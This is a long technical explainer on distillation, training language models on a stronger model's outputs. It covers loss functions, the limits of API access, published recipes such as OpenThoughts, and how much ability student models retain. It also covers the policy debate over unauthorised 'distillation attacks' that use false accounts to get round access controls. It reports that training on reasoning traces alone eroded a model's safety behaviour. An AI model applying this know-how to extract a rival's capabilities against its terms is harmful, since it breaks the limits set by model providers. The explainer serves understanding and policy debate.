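# Distillation from frontier AI models: how rivals train on their outputs, what it gains them, and whether a halt would cap it

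## What is distillation, and why do rival laboratories care about it?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Legislators are now concerned with it because a company can also buy access to a competitor's model like any other customer, train on its outputs, and gain some of what the competitor spent much time and money to develop. Specialists disagree about how much a rival gains this way.

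### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. English text usually has somewhat more tokens than words. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted 16.2 billion words of training text from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next (their vocabulary had 50,257). Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

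Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, and people in the field use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably. Anyone who has the parameter file and the hardware to run it has the model.

Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but often continues a question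 instead of answering it.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model further on example answers until it responds in the same manner. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks without example answers to imitate, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a computer can check the result. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called RL with automatically checkable rewards the new major training stage of 2025 and said it used computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining.

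A teacher's outputs fit most naturally into SFT, where somebody has to supply the example answers anyway. They do not replace the rest of the process. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, made this point to legislators who had been hearing about theft: distillation can shorten or skip some phases of development, but nobody can take a whole model with it. (Helen Toner runs a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

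### Renting a model and owning a copy

Many companies keep a model's parameters on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive its replies. Anthropic does this with its Claude models. Other developers publish the parameters, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with Llama 4. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

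A distiller who uses an API gets only the model's replies, and the provider can log the requests, limit them or close the account. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines can generate as much text as their hardware allows and see the probabilities behind every token, all unobserved. But open-weight models tend to be weaker. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, and a competitor might well pay for access to the stronger models even though that lead is small.

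### Counting the compute

Developers measure the computation that goes into training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A simple rule gives the total to a fair approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. Researchers still use the rule, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calls it "the familiar expression".

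The largest model in the Kaplan experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. By the rule, training it on one pass through a dataset of 23 billion tokens would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about two and a half days. Because compute is proportional to both parameters and tokens, a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute.

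The rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of the text the model is handling, and it covers only training on existing text. Writing new text needs only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but in RL the model has to write a very large number of attempts. This writing accounts for most of RL's compute, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. A developer can't buy these attempts from a competitor, because they have to come from the model being trained.

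### From compressing models to copying them

Distillation is older than chatbots. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and a colleague published a method they called model compression. The most accurate systems at the time were often ensembles, which averaged the predictions of many models and were slow and expensive to run. As Ba and Caruana describe the method in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the developer passes unlabelled data through the ensemble, records its scores, and trains a single small network to reproduce them. Some of the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble and were often just as accurate.

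Ba and Caruana then ran their own speech recognition experiment, and its result explains much of the later interest in distillation. They trained a small network of about 12 million parameters on recordings with the correct labels, and it got 23.1% of the speech sounds wrong. A network of about the same size, trained on the same recordings but with an ensemble's scores in place of the labels, got 21.6% wrong. The ensemble itself got 18.5% wrong, so the copy was far from perfect. Evidently the small network had the capacity for the better solution, but ordinary training could not find it. If something similar holds for today's far larger models, a follower can pay much less than the leader did for the same ability, though a speech experiment from 2014 cannot establish that.

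Three researchers at Google extended the method and gave it its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects what it has learned about how things resemble each other. The label "BMW" contains none of this information, so they trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities.

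A small network trained in the normal way to recognise handwritten digits made 146 errors on the test images. The same network, the student, made 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities produced by a larger network, the teacher, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they corrected one parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s entirely from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

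In all of this work, the same people controlled both the teacher and the student, and they wanted a model that cost less to run. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) instead used another company's model as the teacher. The Stanford team wanted a model that would follow instructions about as well as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which outsiders could reach only through an API. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, used OpenAI's model to generate more in the same style, and ended up with 52,000 pairs for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on these pairs in three hours on eight chips, for less than $100.

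The five student authors compared the two models blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89 for OpenAI's model. The test was small and covered only single replies to everyday requests such as writing an email, and Alpaca's own developers judged it. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also made things up often, even compared with the model it imitated. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. The price still caused alarm. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, considered it a threat to companies like OpenAI.

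The rule for training compute shows why the bill was so low. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, as a rough assumption, one pass over all of them would put about 10 million tokens through 7 billion parameters, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about a five-hundredth of the figure for the Kaplan example, even though the model is more than four times the size. But the $600 covered only the last step. Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA, without which the Stanford team would have had no model to fine-tune.

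### What the word covers now

Alpaca's student learned only from text. Hinton's method needs the teacher's probabilities, and commercial APIs do not expose enough of them, so Interconnects considers distillation in the original sense impossible through an API and prefers the name "synthetic data" for what people do today. However, *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from 2015, the same year as Hinton's paper, already used "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one.

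Current usage is wider still. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, applies the term to training on a stronger model's answers, training on its reasoning traces where available, and using it to grade the student's attempts during RL. A claim that one laboratory "distilled" another's model is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the laboratory built most of its fine-tuning data from the rival's answers, or only that it used the rival's model to grade some of its own model's attempts, and the likely gain is very different in the two cases.

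### Whose teacher, and with whose permission

People also confuse uses of distillation that work the same way but differ in legitimacy. The most ordinary use is a laboratory distilling its own models. Toner told the Senate that Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Nobody objects to this, because Google owns both.

A developer may also distil somebody else's model with permission, either under a contract or because the model is open-weight and its licence allows it. Some open-weight models come with conditions, and those on Meta's Llama models are restrictive. Governments do not object to the practice in general. Sokhansanj quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

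Unauthorised distillation means distilling a model in breach of its owner's terms of service or access rules. The industry usually calls it a "distillation attack". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported it on their services and attributed it to Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) likewise distinguishes a laboratory's routine use of its own models from a competitor's illicit use of them. Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" because the distiller never obtains the parameters or the source code, and because the clearest wrongdoing is the use of false accounts and other ways around access controls.

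The line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is less clear in practice than in the definition. When the Stanford group built Alpaca, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the group cited those terms as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research. Toner describes academic distillation of commercial models as common and largely accepted, as long as the researchers aren't trying to compete. Large companies may also distill their rivals' models. Elon Musk testified in court in 2026 that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

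### Why it matters to rivals, and to a halt

Leading laboratories have reason to object to distillation: they pay for the research, the failed experiments and the computing, and a competitor can then acquire some of the resulting abilities, in Anthropic's words, "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Distillation appeals to rivals partly because it reduces their need for chips. Generating good training text takes a lot of computation, and Interconnects points out that a company short of hardware can in effect rent the teacher model's hardware instead of buying a cluster. Chinese developers have particular reason to do so because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips.

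Sources disagree about how much distillation explains how close the followers are. Anthropic holds that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it also sells the models in question and campaigns for export controls, which the claim supports. Toner thinks distillation helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason, and adds that public information does not show how large its role is. Interconnects doubts that it is crucial.

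The answer matters for the companies' revenues, and also for any halt that governments might agree on, meaning an enforced stop to training models more capable than those that already exist. Such an agreement is easier to reach and to police when only a few developers are near the frontier, and cheap copying adds to their number. If the followers are close mainly because they keep training on the outputs of better and better models, then stopping the leaders would slow the followers too, and perhaps stop them not far behind. If they are close because of their own research, they could continue past the point where the leaders stopped, unless the halt bound them as well. Bengio and colleagues report a lead of less than a year, which is consistent with either explanation. The effect of a halt therefore depends partly on how many developers are near the frontier because copying is cheap, and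 on whether their progress depends on the leaders' progress.

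## How is a model trained on another model's outputs?

A developer can train a student model on a teacher model in three main ways. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, learn to imitate text the teacher has written, or write its own text and learn from the teacher's score for each token. Anyone who has the teacher's parameters can use all three methods. API customers usually get little besides text, so unauthorised distillation mostly means imitating text.

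### Matching the teacher's probabilities

For each possible next token v, a language model computes a raw score z(v), or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T), summing over every token u in the vocabulary

T is the temperature, which the developer chooses. T = 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Suppose a teacher with a vocabulary of three tokens assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising T to 2 flattens these to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so unlikely tokens count for more in training. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Hinton and his colleagues flattened the teacher's probabilities to bring out the information in its wrong answers, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a teacher temperature of 0.5 in its experiments.

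The usual measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the student gives the three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

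Each token drawn from the teacher provides, on average, 0.085 nats of evidence that it came from the teacher rather than the student. An observer who started at even odds would need about 35 such tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the teacher.

Training adjusts the student's parameters to shrink the divergence. If it could change the three logits directly, it would move each in proportion to p − q, which is +0.2 for the first token and −0.1 for each of the others. One set of the teacher's probabilities therefore gives the right correction for every token in the vocabulary at that point in the text.

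### Imitating the teacher's text

A distiller who has only the teacher's answers trains the student to predict them one token at a time. For an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) is the student's probability for token yₜ given the prompt and the tokens before it

This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, except that the text comes from the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains how this loss relates to the KL divergence. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which measures how unpredictable the teacher is. In the example, the cross-entropy of 0.887 is the sum of a divergence of 0.085 and an entropy of 0.802. The student cannot affect the teacher's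 entropy, so reducing the cross-entropy reduces the divergence.

That holds only on average. Seven times in ten, the teacher writes the first token, and the student's logits move in proportion to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The direction is right, but the step is more than twice as large as it should be. Two times in ten, the teacher writes the second token, and the logits move in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, away from the token the teacher prefers. A single sample doesn't show which other tokens the teacher might have written, or how likely they were.

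The distiller can make up for the missing probabilities by training on more text, because the errors from individual samples cancel. Weighting the three possible corrections by their probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same correction the full probabilities would have given. After 100 samples, an estimate of the teacher's 0.7 is typically off by about 0.05, and after 10,000 by about 0.005. In real training the same stretch of text rarely comes up twice, but similar ones do, and they draw on the same parameters, so much of the noise averages out over a large dataset.

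### Scoring what the student writes

Imitating text also leaves the student poorly prepared for its own mistakes. Once in use, it has to continue its own writing, mistakes included, but the teacher's answers contain few examples of how to recover from them. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning theory that, in the worst case, the total damage from small errors grows with the square of an answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the damage. This matters for reasoning traces, which often run to thousands of tokens.

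On-policy distillation trains on the student's own text instead. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its probabilities at each position in that answer, and the developer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer. The teacher doesn't write anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the standard loss, which in the notation used here is

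loss = (1/n) × Σ KL(q‖p), summing over the n positions in an answer the student wrote

This divergence is called the reverse KL because the teacher and student have swapped places in it. For the three-token example, it is 0.092 nats, compared with 0.085 for the forward KL. The difference matters more when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. The forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The reverse KL penalises it for writing text that the teacher gives a low probability, so it may learn one of the teacher's ways of answering and drop the others.

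A variant that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote and scores it with ln(p/q). In the example the scores are +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69, so training makes the first token more likely and the other two less likely. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the method needs even less detail, since replacing the scores with +1 or −1 gave comparable or better results.

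RL also trains on the student's own attempts, but it usually gives one reward for a whole answer. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives little information about which steps were good. On-policy distillation instead gives feedback on every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching a published Qwen3 result on reasoning for a fraction of what RL would have cost.

On-policy distillation is worse in some respects than fine-tuning on the teachers' text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared the two using a student with 1.7 billion parameters and teachers with 8 billion. On a group of agent tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance by the paper's measure, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points on tests outside those tasks, compared with 3.3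 for the on-policy student. A developer who wants one narrow skill might reasonably prefer fine-tuning.

### What an API provides

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher has to supply | Available through a typical commercial API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | A probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position | At best, for a few of the likeliest tokens |
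| Imitating text | The teacher | Answers, preferably with reasoning traces | Yes, although the provider may hide the traces |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities at every position in the student's text | Usually not |

OpenAI's API shows customers only a few of the probabilities a model computes. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log probability of each token the model writes and of up to five likely alternatives. The Java library reference page *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob* puts the limit at 20. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* explains that a distiller can use such a list to approximate a KL loss by comparing the two models only on the teacher's most likely tokens. Newer models may not return even this list. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes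 the API error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

On-policy distillation faces a further obstacle because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and OpenAI's option covers only tokens that OpenAI's model writes. Comparing the two models directly, token by token, also requires a common vocabulary, which *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) explicitly assumes. Some newer software works around the vocabulary requirement, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), but it still has to run the teacher.

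Full probabilities are hard to store, even for the teacher's owner. DeepSeek's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 10,000-token answer would take up more than 2 gigabytes, while the text itself takes up about 40 kilobytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities from it when training the student, which only someone with the teacher's parameters can do.

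### A published recipe: OpenThoughts 3

Companies rarely publish how they build their training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did so in unusual detail in *OpenThoughts*, after more than 1,000 experiments. They wanted to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, into a reasoning model only by fine-tuning it on a teacher model's reasoning traces and answers. They tested each step of the recipe with ablations, experiments that change one step and keep the others fixed. For every variant, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples for roughly $300, trained the Qwen model on it, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

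The researchers first tested 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher throughout. The best source of programming questions led to an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Whether people or models had written the questions mattered much less. The best machine-written mathematics set led to a score of 58.8% on the mathematics tests, and the best human-written set to 58.5%. Drawing programming questions from sixteen sources instead of the best two lowered the average score from 41.3% to 36.4%.

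Next they filtered the questions. For programming, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a model answer every question and kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these filters raised scores by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in programming.

The teacher then answered each remaining question 16 times. In the ablations, training on a few questions with many answers each worked about as well as training on many questions with one answer each. This helps distillers, who may struggle to find good questions but can buy as many answers as their budget allows.

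No filter in any subject clearly beat keeping all the answers, so the final recipe has none. In mathematics, the team generated 63,200 answers and tried several ways of picking the better half. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6%, while training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0%. Filtering may still help larger students. In the project's earlier work, removing unverified answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

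The project compared teachers last, and that comparison produced its best-known result. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times larger and scored slightly higher on average on the project's tests. The student averaged 44.2% with QwQ-32B as the teacher for programming and 42.3% with R1. For mathematics, it averaged 44.2% with QwQ-32B and 41.6% with R1. The safer reading is that a teacher's test scores do not predict how well it teaches. The result does not support the stronger claim, sometimes drawn from it, that weak models make good teachers, because QwQ-32B averaged 64.2% across twelve tests, close to R1's 65.3%, and was well ahead on one of the programming tests.

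Further trials with Claude 3.7, a closed model from Anthropic, gave a similar result. When the team replaced R1's answers with Claude's in a set of 1,000 mathematics questions, the student's score on a standard mathematics test fell from 95.4% to 87.0%. Nathan Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that open projects often have trouble switching to the strongest available teacher, and that a smaller, less obvious model frequently works better. If so, a distiller may not need the most advanced closed model.

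The finished dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Generating the answers took 22,000 hours of chip time. Training took another 25,000 hours on an older type of chip, or about two days on 512 of them. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the student model's score rose from 8% to 53%, about 15 points above that of the same-size model DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

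The model also became less safe. On a test of 400 harmful requests, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. The dataset contained no safety examples, and training only on reasoning had eroded the original model's caution.

### Cold-start data

OpenThoughts stops after fine-tuning. A lab building a leading model in 2026 goes on to reinforcement learning (RL) and uses a teacher's text mainly to prepare the model for it. In a common form of RL, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore train the model beforehand on worked examples, called "cold-start" data, so that it succeeds at least some of the time.

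These examples can also come from a developer's own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek took reasoning traces from R1-Zero, an earlier model of its own that had learned by RL without worked examples. The company had some of the traces reworked into a more readable style, then prompted a language model to rewrite others to match. DeepSeek calls the number of examples small, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts it in the thousands, but Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives more than 100,000. After a round of RL, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning answers from the improved model and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned on the mixture, in effect using the model as its own teacher, and ran RL again.

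Training on a competitor's traces lets a laboratory skip some of this work. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, considers cold-start data the main use of distillation. He says it works especially well in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the developer continues next-token training on selected material. Without distillation, he argues, a laboratory can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones, train on them and repeat, though this takes some compute. Lambert also says distillation is used in midtraining, as well as in supervised fine-tuning, with datasets of about a million prompts. He thinks it helps most when a laboratory enters a field in which it has little data of its own, and adds that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

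### Writing tasks, cleaning data and judging answers

A teacher can therefore be useful for its questions as well as its answers. Alpaca's developers had already got most of their instructions from OpenAI's model. The science questions that worked best for OpenThoughts included some extracted by a language model from organic chemistry textbooks. RL increases the demand for questions because the model needs tasks to attempt. Agents, which use tools over many steps, need whole simulated workplaces. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes synthesizing agent data on a large scale and using RL in both real and synthetic environments.

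Models can also write the tests that check an answer, though not always well. OpenThoughts used GPT-4o-mini to write tests for Python programs and kept the programs that passed. A student model trained on those programs scored 36.0% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on an unfiltered sample scored 38.5%.

Cleaning happens earlier, when the developer prepares text for pretraining, midtraining or fine-tuning. The teacher selects or rewrites existing text. Guha and colleagues also tried this, searching a large collection of web pages for passages that resembled reasoning traces and using language models to put them into a form suitable for fine-tuning.

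During the RL stage, the model's answers have to be graded. A program can check a sum, but grading an essay requires reading it. Developers used to train a separate reward model on human ratings to do this. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek instead wrote marking guides and had the model in training grade attempts against them. RL improved the model's grading along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this method needed only a small set of human annotations.

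A laboratory training a model with RL could pay to use a competitor's model as the judge that grades the attempts. The commentator Ben Thompson had suggested that distillation now happens during RL, and Lambert wrote his post to disagree. Lambert argues that judges give a noisy signal in RL and that a frontier model is too expensive to use at that scale. The cost argument is plausible because a judge has to read a very large number of attempts, but it applies less to a laboratory that uses the expensive judge on a small sample, for example to start training a cheaper judge of its own.

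### Distilling from several teachers at once

RL on one kind of task can undo what a model has learned about another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which has become a common last stage of training. The team, mostly at Xiaomi and Peking University, first fine-tuned a base model on a broad mixture of examples. They then trained separate copies with RL, each on one domain: mathematics, following instructions, or software engineering. The student was the fine-tuned model without this RL. It wrote answers to prompts from all three domains, and the specialist for each domain scored those answers token by token.

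The combined model scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is the student before this stage and 1 is the level of the specialists. Running RL on all the domains together scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' text scored 0.82. Specialist teams could also work in parallel without disturbing one another. Xiaomi later used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models that use it.

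DeepSeek replaced its combined RL stage with this method and used more than ten teachers. Its loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each teacher i:

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(q‖pᵢ)

Moonshot itself built all nine of Kimi K3's teacher models, which covered three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that with this method the student learns some domains much better than others, partly because the loss is summed over tokens, which gives domains with long answers more weight. The assigned specialist may also be wrong. In the training set used for *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), it was correct on only 52.9% of examples, although at least one teacher was correct on 65.7%.

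A competitor's model would be a poor fit for this stage even if its owner released the probabilities. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger open-weight model that is better at mathematics. The student then scored 52% on AIME 2026, compared with 65% under the original specialist and 54% before the stage began. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The specialist had started as a copy of the student and still wrote similarly. The larger model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student learned mostly what to avoid.

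## How much of the teacher's ability reaches the student?

How much a student gains depends largely on what it learned in pretraining. In 2023, weak base models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style but gained little of its ability. Two years later, stronger base models trained on reasoning traces came close to their teacher in mathematics, but fell further behind on tests that depend on stored knowledge.

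### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca's near tie with OpenAI's model led many people to expect that open models would soon catch up with closed ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. They didn't need the API, because users had already posted plenty of conversations online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

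On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Adding more ChatGPT text didn't help. The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitator with the most training 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked again, 83%. In one example, an imitator explained a machine learning algorithm using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but got the content completely wrong.

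Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% on that test before imitation, 15% after training on the broad mix of conversations, and 27% after training on the 6,000 questions and answers. ChatGPT scored 31%.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to draw on it. Training a model to state facts it never learned may only teach it to guess. The scores they reported are now out of date. They used weak base models and trained on ordinary chat rather than long reasoning traces, and they noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and no RL. But their explanation still fits most of what later experiments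 found.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

In January 2025 DeepSeek repeated the exercise with a better teacher, better students and text that included reasoning. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1 itself. The table gives scores for R1 and its Qwen students from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. MATH consists of competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers.

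| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students did no RL, which is how the teacher's line of models had acquired the skill. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts in total. The 32-billion-parameter student acquired most of that skill by imitation alone. In 2023, by contrast, imitation had left scores in programming and problem solving unchanged.

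Smaller students lose more of the teacher's ability, but how much more varies widely by benchmark. The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, it scored 8.8 points above chance and the teacher scored 46.5 points above, so the student kept 19% of the teacher's margin over chance.

Part of the difference between the two mathematics tests comes from the length of the solutions. As a rough illustration, if one wrong step ruins an answer, a model that gets 99.5% of steps right will solve 95% of ten-step problems and 78% of fifty-step problems. A model that gets 97.5% of steps right will solve 78% and 28%. A small drop in reliability therefore lowers scores much more on long problems than on short ones. Real models check their work and recover from some errors, so this arithmetic is too simple, but its results are surprisingly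 close to the scores of R1 and its smallest student.

MATH is also too easy to separate the larger models well. R1 got 2.7% of the problems wrong and the 32-billion-parameter student got 5.7% wrong, about twice as many, though their scores differ by only three percentage points. And DeepSeek built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics.

GPQA depends more than AIME on knowledge of chemistry, physics and biology, which a model has to store in its parameters. R1 has about 670 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for any one token. The 32-billion-parameter student does almost as much computation per token but has only a twentieth as many parameters in which to store knowledge. This may be why it kept 91% of R1's AIME score but only 80% of R1's lead over guessing on GPQA.

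A longer reasoning trace does not make up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including some of R1's students. It made those students continue past the point where they would have stopped, up to twelve times per question, and found that the extra reasoning was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. A distiller who collects traces therefore gets many demonstrations of how to use knowledge but relatively little of the knowledge itself.

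### A thousand examples

If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the student already has, it shouldn't take much text. Two projects from early 2025 support this. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose just 1,000 questions for their difficulty, diversity and quality, and paired each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini. After fine-tuning on these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 50% on AIME 2024. It scored 57% when they also made it keep reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On competition mathematics, it beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27%.

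DeepSeek's student model of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different teachers, but it suggests that extra examples keep helping, though each adds less. The s1 team later replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

*LIMO* (2025) reports that a model trained on only hundreds of examples beat models trained on a hundred times more data by 40.5 percentage points. It says this depends on the base model having learned enough about the subject in pretraining, and on the examples showing it well how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise takes the s1 result as evidence that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

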